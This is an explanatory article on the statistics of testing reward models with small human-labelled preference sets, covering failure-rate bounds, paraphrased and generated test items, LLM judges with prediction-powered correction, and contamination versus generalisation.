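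Fifty source items are a borderline case. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from econometrics that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about fifty clusters. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied a cluster bootstrap to twenty items, each with 84 responses spread over paraphrases and other conditions. For one effect on harmful responses, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, but the bootstrap gave 0.18. Some bootstrap draws contained almost no variation in harmful behaviour, which made their error estimates unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the draws. A more cautious reading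 is that twenty items were too few to settle the question, even with 1,680 responses.

### No failures in 500 rows

A developer may want to show that a failure is rare, for example that a reward model almost never prefers a dangerous response to a safe one. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

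q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero failures in 50 items puts an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, and zero failures in 500 independent items lowers that bound to about 0.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an upper bound of 0.57% for a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts.

Adding near-identical copies to a holdout set doesn't reduce the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the reward model fails on 2% of source items, and fails on every wording of those. It has a 36% chance of passing on all fifty originals, because the sample may contain none of the items it fails on. Adding 450 copies leaves that chance at 36%, whereas with 500 independent items it would be about 0.004%. If the model passes on all 500 rows, the upper bound is therefore still 6%, the same as for the fifty originals.

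If the wordings differ enough for a failure to show up in some and not others, the copies do help. It is tempting to put the effective sample size into the formula above, which gives bounds of 4.9% for ρ = 0.8 and 2.2% for ρ = 0.3. Kaur advises against this because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no failures. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which has the same structure as the Bayesian one above. With d = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that one source item shows no failure in m wordings is the product of

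1 − qd/(d + j), for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

Raising this to the fiftieth power and setting it equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 3.6% for ρ = 0.8 and 1.4% for ρ = 0.3.

ρ can't be estimated from a set without failures, because the results don't vary between items or within them. A value of ρ estimated from the reward model's ordinary ranking errors may not apply to dangerous errors, since a model can be inconsistent about style but consistently wrong about one type of poison. Without separate evidence about how dangerous errors vary with wording, 6% is the only safe bound.

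A report should also count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is the document that the AI company Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. On 328 prompts, Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal in four cases. Counted by prompt, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the document doesn't include the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so a reader can't work out the failure rate per response.

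### What copies measure well

Any single wording may happen to help or hurt the reward model. Splitting the variance formula into two parts separates this accident from the choice of source items:

Var(overall average) = ρσ²/K + (1 − ρ)σ²/(Km).

Reworded copies reduce only the part of the noise that comes from wording. An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the only way to average over this noise is to change the text.

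Copies are especially useful when one wording affects every item at once, as an instruction or template does. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a variance formula for N items that each appear in the same V prompt wordings. Leaving out terms for other sources of noise, it is

Var(average) = σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_item×wording/(NV).

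The middle term doesn't contain N. If all fifty pairs use one awkward template, labelling 5,000 more in the same template will not average out its effect, but trying several templates will.

Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions within a subject contributed 72% of the variance, while all the wording terms together contributed 2.7%. With a limited budget, it was therefore best to add questions first. Once the available questions ran out, averaging over wordings eventually cut the error to about half that of using a single wording. A gain that large must be in accuracy on that pool of questions, because uncertainty about questions outside it would have been much larger than the effect of wording. On a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge model 44%, so adding judges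 was more useful than adding wordings.

Pooling reworded copies with the originals also changes what the score estimates, so it can move the score as well as narrow its error bar. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language models' accuracy on the original wording of questions with their average accuracy over the original and its paraphrases. On school mathematics, the average was lower for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, some models' scores rose and others fell. People who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that they kept the original meaning, so faulty paraphrases may explain part of the drop.

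If users phrase requests in many ways, accuracy over those phrasings may be more relevant to a developer than accuracy on fifty tidy prompts, which may give too favourable a picture. A 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST similarly estimates benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy separately. The news site ExecutiveGov explains benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy as performance across a broader population of similar ones. Rewording fifty pairs adds new phrasings without adding new subjects.

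The developer still has to decide which phrasings count. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, calls this "a substantive decision, not a technical one". A language model's polished paraphrases may look nothing like hurried users' requests. Bayizere adds that changing the surface form can produce a new observation when the form is part of what the model has to judge. In a holdout set about writing style, a reworded response may well be a new case, but it then needs a new human label.

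The mix of wordings also affects measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly in their original wording and 74% in each of nine noisier rewordings. The average over all ten is 74.6%. If only one user in five writes in the noisier way, accuracy in use will be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 74% = 78.8%. Reporting accuracy separately for originals and copies lets a developer weight each by how often users write that way, and using wordings from real requests helps estimate those weights.

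## Generated test items and model-made labels

Rewording fifty preference pairs can't produce a fifty-first source item, but a language model can write new ones. A developer might ask it for 5,000 prompts on subjects that users raise, sample two responses to each, and have a second model mark the better response. None of these pairs derives from the original fifty, so the ceiling on the effective sample size of reworded copies doesn't apply. (A generator does tend to repeat itself, so 5,000 prompts may contain far fewer distinct cases.)

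No person has looked at the new pairs, so any extra information comes from the two models' training. The generator learned what users tend to ask, and the judge learned which responses people tend to prefer. If the reward model is meant to match the preferences of practising lawyers, the judge helps only as far as its training reflects those preferences. The fifty human labels are the developer's direct evidence of whether it does.

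### Two ways to label a generated pair

The labeller is usually a judge model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a pairwise version, in which the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie.

Another method sets the label when the item is written. In *RMGAP*, language models wrote each prompt to suit one of four responses. Two models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers inspected a random 20% by hand. The 1,097 finished instances yield 39,492 comparisons, because each has twelve prompts (counting paraphrases) and each prompt has three unsuitable responses.

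The best of 24 reward models agreed with these constructed labels in 69.97% of comparisons. Some of the disagreements are presumably the reward model's errors, and in others people may also disagree with the label. To separate the two, people would have to choose between the responses without knowing which one the prompt was written for.

### Less variance, more bias

An estimate can be wrong by chance or because of a systematic bias. The usual measure of total error combines the two:

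total error = √( bias² + standard error² ).

The figures below are in percentage points, for a reward model whose true ranking accuracy is 80%.

| Test set | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 human-labelled pairs | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 200 human-labelled pairs | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 generated pairs, slightly biased | 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 generated pairs, more biased | 6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

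The generated set is better than the fifty real pairs if its bias is below about 5.6 points, and better than 200 real pairs if its bias is below 2.8 points.

The developer can calculate the standard error but doesn't know the bias. If the generated set gives a score of 86%, the usual 95% interval runs from 85% to 87% and excludes the true value. The interval from the fifty real pairs, 69% to 91%, is wide but contains it. Comparing the two scores doesn't establish whether the generated set is biased, because a gap of 6 points is only about one standard error on the smaller set.

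### How a judge's mistakes affect the score

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for the bias that a judge introduces. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy. Let t be the share of its correct rankings that the judge counts as correct, and f the share of its wrong rankings that the judge also counts as correct. Then

bias = f(1 − a) − (1 − t)a.

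Suppose a is 80%, t is 95% and f is 50%. The judge then shares half of the reward model's mistakes, perhaps because both learned to favour long answers. The bias is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8, or +6 points, even though the judge picks the same response as people in 86% of pairs. For a judge with the same agreement rate whose mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, the bias is −8.4 points. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to the bias, which could be anything from −14 to +14 points at 86% agreement.

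A judge can also put models in the wrong order, and Dorner and colleagues proved that it can even reverse the true ranking completely. This can happen when several reward models are all right wherever the judge is right, and differ only in how many of the judge's mistaken pairs they get right. Each extra pair that a reward model gets right then lowers its judged score. In a more realistic test, the researchers used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU. Of these answers, 79% were correct, but scoring against them put the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024 badly out of order.

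Correcting an LLM judge's scores for a suspected bias can make them worse if people share the judge's preference. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the length of machine-written summaries correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores, and adjusting for length made it harder to find the best summaries. The adjustment helped on a benchmark where the human labellers didn't favour length. Measuring the judge's error against human labels is safer than guessing which of its preferences people share.

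### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct a large number of judged results. Let s be 1 if the reward model's ranking matches the human label and 0 if not, and let s̃ be the same result according to the judge. With n labelled pairs and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ).

The first term is the judge's average result on the unlabelled pairs, and the second corrects that average using the judge's average error on the labelled pairs.

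Suppose the developer has 5,000 unlabelled pairs from the same source as the fifty, such as real user prompts with two responses each. The judge labels all 5,050 pairs, and the results on the original fifty are as follows.

| Reward model's ranking | Judge counts it as correct | Judge counts it as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 38 | 2 |
| Wrong according to people | 5 | 5 |

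People count 40 of the 50 rankings as correct (80%), and the judge counts 43 (86%). On the 5,000 unlabelled pairs, the judged accuracy is 84%, so the corrected estimate is 84 + (80 − 86) = 78%. This is below 80% because the reward model's judged accuracy was higher on the 50 pairs than on the larger sample, which suggests that the 50 were a slightly lucky draw.

The standard error is

√( Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n ) = √( 0.134/5,000 + 0.136/50 ) ≈ 0.052,

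or 5.2 points, compared with 5.7 for the human labels alone.

Giving the judge less weight improves on this. The weighted estimate is the human-labelled accuracy plus λ times the difference between the two judged accuracies. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that it remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The best weight is

λ = Cov(s, s̃) / ( (1 + n/N) Var(s̃) ),

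which is about 0.59 here. The estimate becomes 80 + 0.59 × (84 − 86) = 78.8%, with a standard error of 4.8 points. The judge has made fifty labels worth about 68.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each additional LLM-judged example reduces the variance without adding bias. But judging a million pairs instead of 5,000 would lower the standard error by only about a hundredth of a point, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having just fifty human labels.

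### When the correction beats the labels alone

The unweighted correction helps only if the judge's labels follow the human labels closely enough. With plenty of unlabelled pairs, this means Var(s − s̃) must be smaller than Var(s). In the example, these are 0.136 and 0.16, so the correction helps slightly.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) includes two cases in which using a model's predictions increased the number of labelled points needed to detect an effect. In a study of deforestation, the number rose from 35 to 40 because the predictor was weak. In a study of proteins, the predictor was good, but the number rose from 652 to 869 because there were only 1,000 unlabelled examples.

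Weighting should prevent such losses, since a useless judge can receive a weight of zero. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what this costs. For normally distributed data, the weighted method beats the labels alone only if the correlation between judged and human results exceeds

1 / √(n − 2),

which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Using the same labels to choose the weight and estimate the accuracy also tends to make the error bar too narrow. The remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the labels, estimate the accuracy on the other half, swap the halves and average the results. This raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.21. Right-or-wrong results aren't normally distributed, so these figures are a rough guide, but the correlation of 0.52 in the fifty-pair example is well above them.

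Under the planning rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of labels saved is about R², the square of that correlation. In the example, R² is 0.27, so a developer who would otherwise need 68 labels needs about 50. The paper's formulas become less accurate below 20 labels. They also assume independent items, so several pairs from one conversation would need extra care.

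### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that even with unlimited judged pairs, n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − R²). This limit applies to unbiased methods when the results are binary, the labelled pairs are a random sample, and the method doesn't model how results depend on the prompt. They also proved that R² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under these conditions, a judge can at best double the value of the labels.

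The second condition is easy to check for reward models because the reward model and the judge both pick the better of two responses. The limit applies whenever the reward model is at least as accurate as the judge.

Suppose the reward model and the judge are each right 80% of the time. Of every 100 rankings, the reward model gets 20 wrong. In the best case, the judge flags all 20 errors but also flags 20 correct rankings. Half of its flags are then false, R² is 0.375, and 50 labels are worth at most 80. The gain approaches the full doubling only as both accuracies approach 100%.

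Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on real data. On MMLU, the factor was below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared the responses of six chatbots, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little, to slightly above two for one model that was 5% less accurate than the judge.

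Those judges are old, and a much better judge can save more. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four. Savings can also be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Better judges help less when people disagree about the labels. If two annotators agreed 80% of the time, as in *LegalRewardBench*, and all pairs were equally contested, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label only 89% of the time. A reward model that made the same choices would do equally well. The judge would then mark all the reward model's rankings correct, and because its verdicts would never vary, they would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

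The proof covers only unbiased methods, so accepting a little bias is another way around the limit. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and restrict those error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. In the fifty-pair example, the judge caught five of the ten wrong rankings, so their method would restrict its detection rate to between roughly 34% and 66%. In their tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30%, which lowers the typical error by about 16%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

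### When the items are generated too

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled pairs come from the same distribution. Unlabelled real prompts can satisfy this, but generated ones may not. Suppose generated pairs are easier than real ones, and the judged accuracy on them is 90%. Subtracting the judge's 6-point error on the real pairs gives 84%. If the true accuracy on real pairs is 80%, this estimate is still 4 points too high, because the correction doesn't account for the generated pairs being easier.

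Reworded copies are no better as the unlabelled set. If judged accuracy is the same on the copies as on the originals, the two judged terms cancel and leave the original 80%.

Two studies tested on tabular data whether generated items can still improve an estimate. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues introduced 3S Testing, a method for measuring a classifier's accuracy on small subgroups. They trained a generator on the real test set, produced extra synthetic people for each subgroup, and compared the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on a much larger set of real data. Across five medical and financial datasets, the synthetic estimates for small subgroups were generally closer to the accuracy on the larger set than estimates from the real test set alone. For groups defined by two features, such as race and sex, the average error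 fell from 20.29 to 11.90.

The generator had no outside data, but it could help because it learned relationships from the whole test set, about 2,100 people in one experiment, and applied them to small subgroups. A developer with fifty preference pairs has no larger labelled set for the generator to learn from, although a language model has knowledge from its own training. The choice of generator also greatly affected the accuracy estimates. For a group that made up 86% of one dataset, the estimate was off by 0.3 points with the best generator and 26 with the worst. For a group that made up 9%, even the best generator's estimate was off by 17.6 points. With fewer than ten real examples in a subgroup, the method's uncertainty intervals became too wide to be useful.

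Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derived a bound instead of a single estimate. Their method divides the data into regions around the real examples and searches for generated points that make the bound as tight as possible. With many generated points, the bound is approximately

true error ≥ error on generated points − mismatch with nearby real points − allowance for sampling error.

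The share of generated points in each region must follow the real distribution, which the researchers approximate with the generator itself. They recommend several hundred labelled examples and haven't tested the method on text. The method also gives only a lower bound on a model's error, but a developer who wants to know whether a reward model is good enough needs an upper bound.

The experiments used 500 labelled examples from each of three datasets, with the rarer class deliberately over-represented. For one classifier on bank marketing data, the true error was 9.7%. The method gave a lower bound of 8.5%, while the plain error on generated data was 18.4% and resampling the 500 examples gave 20.8%. This comparison favours the method, because the generator was trained on the same large dataset that defined the true error, and anyone who knew the real class proportions could have reweighted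 the skewed sample. When the researchers instead trained three generators on the small set, the plain error on generated data for another classifier was between 36% and 47%, although its true error was 10.5%. The bounds were much closer, at 8.3% to 9.3%.

Neither study involved preference pairs, and there appears to be no published comparison of a generated preference holdout with a fresh human-labelled one. Some researchers avoid the problem by using generated data only for training. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) puts the generated pairs in the training set and uses the human-labelled ones as the test set.

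Generated items are more useful for finding failures than for measuring how common they are. A generator can write fifty examples of a rare behaviour, so nobody has to search through thousands of conversations to find them. If a person confirms the label, a mistake on one of these examples is real, but the failure rate on generated prompts may be far from the rate in actual use.

A developer can check generated pairs against real ones before using them for measurement, but the check needs many labels. The developer would need about 370 human-labelled real pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point bias in a set of 5,000 generated pairs. Those 370 pairs alone would already measure the reward model's accuracy with a standard error of 2.1 points. The bias may also differ for the next reward model, because it depends on which mistakes that model shares with the judge.

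## Memorisation, shallow generalisation and real generalisation

A developer who trains a reward model on reworded or generated pairs hopes to improve its ranking accuracy on the holdout set. The value of any improvement depends on how far it extends beyond the training pairs.

Memorisation is a gain only on the source items in the training data, either just in their original wording or also when paraphrased. Shallow generalisation is a gain that extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Real generalisation is a gain that also extends to other datasets that require the same skill. A single training run can produce some of each.

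These definitions describe what a model can do, whatever its training data contained. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) takes the same approach to contamination, which usually means that test items are in the training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes some test items, so *ConStat* checks whether a high score carries over to reworded items, new items of the same kind and other benchmarks for the same task.

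### Five levels of test

Suppose a legal team labels 400 preference pairs about tenancy law, and a developer trains a reward model on them along with paraphrased copies and copies with typos. Five tests, from least to most demanding, show how far the model generalises.

| Level | Test | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New rewordings of the training pairs | The model recognises only the exact text |
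| 2 | Unseen pairs from the same legal team | It recognises only the training pairs |
| 3 | Unseen pairs with a kind of perturbation absent from training, such as translation into Spanish and back | It copes only with paraphrases and typos |
| 4 | Tenancy pairs that another team wrote and labelled | It relies on peculiarities of the first team's data |
| 5 | Lawyers' judgements of a policy trained with the reward | Its scores break down on the responses that optimisation finds |

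Researchers working on reward models often treat any unseen pairs as a test of generalisation. Razin and colleagues define generalisation as ranking accuracy on preference data unseen in training, and cite five earlier papers that measure it the same way. That definition covers both a random tenth held out from the training file and a dataset from another country, although the second is a much harder test.

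Testing on another dataset can take few labels. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of unlabelled prompts and selects the pairs of responses on which two reward models disagree most. A judge then picks the better response in only those pairs. This ranks reward models efficiently, but it can't estimate their accuracy in ordinary use, because the selected pairs are unusually contentious.

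A poor result on another dataset is harder to interpret than a good one. The second legal team may prefer complete answers where the first preferred short ones, and then even a reward model that has learned the first team's taste perfectly will lose accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues also warn that small differences between benchmarks can affect scores, and they consider failure to transfer between benchmarks the least serious of the three kinds of failure they test for.

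Only the fifth test covers a trained policy's responses. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on those responses.

### A lookup table and a template

A program can do well on reworded questions without generalising. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, built a program that finds the training question most similar in meaning to a test question and returns its stored answer. They tested it on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. No test question appeared word for word in the training set, but about a third had a paraphrase there, such as "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" for "who played pink in the movie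 the wall".

The lookup program correctly answered 69.4% of the paraphrased questions, 7.0% of questions where only the answer had appeared in training, and 0.0% of questions where neither the question nor the answer had. Its overall score was 26.7%, slightly above the 26.5% for BART, a neural network trained on the same questions. It was therefore impossible to tell from the overall score that the program could only recall answers.

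A reward model could behave the same way, by matching a reworded prompt to one from training and preferring the response closest to the one it memorised as preferred. It would rank every wording of a training pair correctly but perform at chance on all other pairs. This failure would show up in tests on unseen pairs but not in tests on new rewordings of training pairs.

A learned template is harder to detect than memorisation, because it also works on some unseen items. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) built a simple system that turns English questions into database queries. It picks a query template from the training set and fills the slots with words from the question. It can use the same template for "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" by changing the course name,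 but it can't compose a new kind of query.

When the researchers split the data by question, this system scored 80% on questions about university courses and 95% on questions about restaurants. The course dataset had 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries, so most test questions had a matching template in training. When the researchers instead kept all questions with the same query on one side of the split, the system scored 0% on both datasets. Neural systems' scores also fell sharply, though one fell only from 66% to 40% on a set of geography questions. Whether the template system generalises to "unseen items" therefore depends on whether "item" means a question or a query.

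Preference data can also contain templates. In the mathematics benchmark that Wu and colleagues altered, only the correct solutions had boxed answers, so a reward model that rewarded only boxes would rank every unseen pair from that source correctly. It would do no better than chance on a mathematics dataset without boxes.

A lower score on reworded items may not be a sign of memorisation. Rewording also raised some scores, so Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

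Dekoninck and colleagues deal with this by comparing the suspect model with others. They first plot how a set of reference models scores on the original benchmark and on a reworded or otherwise similar one. The estimated inflation is then

actual score on the original − score expected from the result on the similar benchmark.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark. Reference models that do this well typically score 37% on the original, but the suspect model scores 72%, so its score is inflated by 35 points. If the rewording had just made the questions harder or easier for all models, the reference models' scores would have moved too. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on test items. It detected 89% of the cases where the gain should depend on wording and 98% of those where it should be limited to the trained items. A developer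 could apply the same correction to a reward model by scoring several other reward models on the original and reworded pairs.

### Training on half a benchmark

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of how far training on altered copies generalises. It uses semantic duplicates, which are training examples worded differently from a test item, where learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the item. The researchers split each of three benchmarks in half, trained a model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related control benchmark.

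The model was Olmo 3 7B, whose training data is public. Two of the benchmarks test reasoning. MuSR has 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each, and ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. The third, MBPP, has short Python programming tasks. For MuSR, the researchers made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the original's facts, sometimes after changing ones that didn't affect the solution. For MBPP, they paraphrased each task and wrote alternative programs. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. The control benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR, HumanEval for MBPP and ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic.

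The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The study gives a single score before training for both halves.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, before training | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates (new story, same facts) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| **MBPP**, before training | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
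| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| **ZebraLogic**, before training | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Semantic duplicates (all three changes) | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

On MuSR, training on either exact copies or semantic duplicates raised scores by about 20 points on both seen and unseen stories, so an ordinary comparison of training and held-out accuracy would show no overfitting. All the stories come from one generator that assembles facts about means, motive and opportunity, so the model may have learned how to sort such facts, much as the database system learned query templates. Training on texts that were similar to the stories but not duplicates changed the score by less than 3 points, so similarity of subject can't explain the gain.

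The control score stayed flat, as it would under shallow generalisation, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective before training, and random guessing scores about 24%. A model that can hardly do a task may fail to improve on it even if its reasoning has improved elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

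The training examples also included step-by-step reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the reasoning instead, the MuSR scores were 4 to 5 points lower. Some of the gain therefore came from the quality of the reasoning, and a reward model trained only on which response won would not get this benefit.

The results on MBPP were different. Exact copies added 16.6 points on seen tasks but only 2.4 on unseen ones, so most of that gain was memorisation. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on seen tasks and 7.2 on unseen ones, and accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. HumanEval also consists of short programming tasks, so by the definitions above this looks like real generalisation. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier draft, suggested that the varied set of paraphrases and alternative programs had forced the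 model to generalise.

This is encouraging for improving a model by rewording its training data, but the numbers are small. If the scores are treated as independent, the 7.2-point gain on unseen tasks is about 1.5 standard errors and the HumanEval gain is about 2.2. The duplicates contained both new wordings and new solutions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on seen puzzles and 6.5 on unseen ones. Paraphrases had little effect, and combining paraphrasing, shuffling and substitution lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both seen and unseen puzzles. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their accompanying reasoning too different from the test items. Each change preserved the solution, so perturbations can make training data worse even when they keep the label correct.

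Earlier training complicates two of these results. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so many "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. Its training data also contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP test task. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control for ZebraLogic because it consists of science questions.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

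Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens by accident, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how common duplicates are. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data and found that roughly 4 in every 10,000 examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP task. They then trained three models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR stories, four for each of 125 seen stories. The ordinary examples came from Olmo 3's later training data, which contained no MuSR duplicates.

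The table gives accuracy on seen and unseen stories after ten passes over the data.

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen stories by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain. Its two runs were indistinguishable on unseen stories after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because accuracy in the run without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

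Exact copies raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on unseen stories by about 12 points compared with training without duplicates. Accuracy on seen stories was a further 25 points higher, and this extra gain is memorisation. Under other conditions, copies can produce memorisation alone. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* added copies of a mathematics test to the initial training data of models with up to 344 million parameters, and attributed the gains to superficial memorisation. Those models were more than twenty times smaller than Olmo 3 7B and were trained on the copies at a different stage.

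Only the number of duplicates per test item is "realistic". That rate came from programming tasks rather than murder mysteries, and the duplicates made up 5% of the training data because all 125 stories had them at once. The effect could be smaller or larger in a much larger training run.

### What carries over to preference pairs

Spiesberger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and tested the model on questions with fixed answers. Any conclusion about preference holdouts drawn from their results is therefore an inference.

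Developers commonly make a holdout set by setting aside a random part of one preference dataset. The two parts then share annotators, prompt sources and the models that wrote the responses. If these annotators like bulleted lists, a reward model can learn to favour lists, and its accuracy will rise on both the training pairs and the holdout. Comparing the two scores will reveal memorisation but, as with MuSR, not shallow generalisation. Augmentation could add to the problem, since more copies of pairs from one source train the model further on that source's patterns.

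A control set of pairs from another source would help distinguish these cases. If augmentation raises accuracy from 80% to 88% on the original holdout but accuracy on the control set stays at 75%, the gain is probably shallow. But a small control set can't reliably show that accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose it has fifty pairs, and the reward models trained with and without augmentation disagree on ten of them, with each model right on five. The measured change is zero, but its standard error is √10 / 50, or 6.3 points, so a real gain of 8 or even 12 points could be missed.

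Shallow generalisation may be all that a developer needs. If a reward model will only judge answers to one company's tenancy questions, unseen questions from that company are the right test. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues similarly note that, for database questions, a split by question is informative if the dataset covers everything users will ask. This condition is harder to meet when a policy is optimised against the reward model, because optimisation changes the responses that the reward model has to judge, even if the prompts are familiar.

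### Split first, perturb afterwards

A developer should split the source items into training and test sets before perturbing them, so that copies of the same item don't end up in both.

Suppose a developer makes nine rewordings of each of the fifty human-labelled pairs, shuffles the 500 rows and sets aside 100 for testing. The chance that a given test row has no other version in the training set is less than one in a million. A lookup table that matches rewordings to their originals would score 100% on this test but 50% on new pairs.

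A less extreme reward model would also score much higher than its accuracy on new pairs. If it ranks 70% of new pairs correctly and has memorised the labels of 60% of the source items it trained on, it will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. Making fewer copies helps little. With one rewording per pair and the same random split, about 81% of test rows would still have their other version in the training set, and the lookup table would score about 90%.

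If the developer splits first, forty source items and all their copies go into training and ten originals go into the test. The lookup table then scores about 50% and the other reward model about 70%. Ten pairs give a very rough estimate, with a standard error of about 14 points at 70% accuracy. To test on all fifty items, the developer can train five reward models, each on a different forty, and test each on the ten it has not seen.

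Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated the error on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 random points and labelled a random 10% of them as positive. They used SMOTE, a method that creates extra examples of the rarer class from existing ones. They measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.48 when they created the extra examples after splitting the data, but 0.95 when they created them before.

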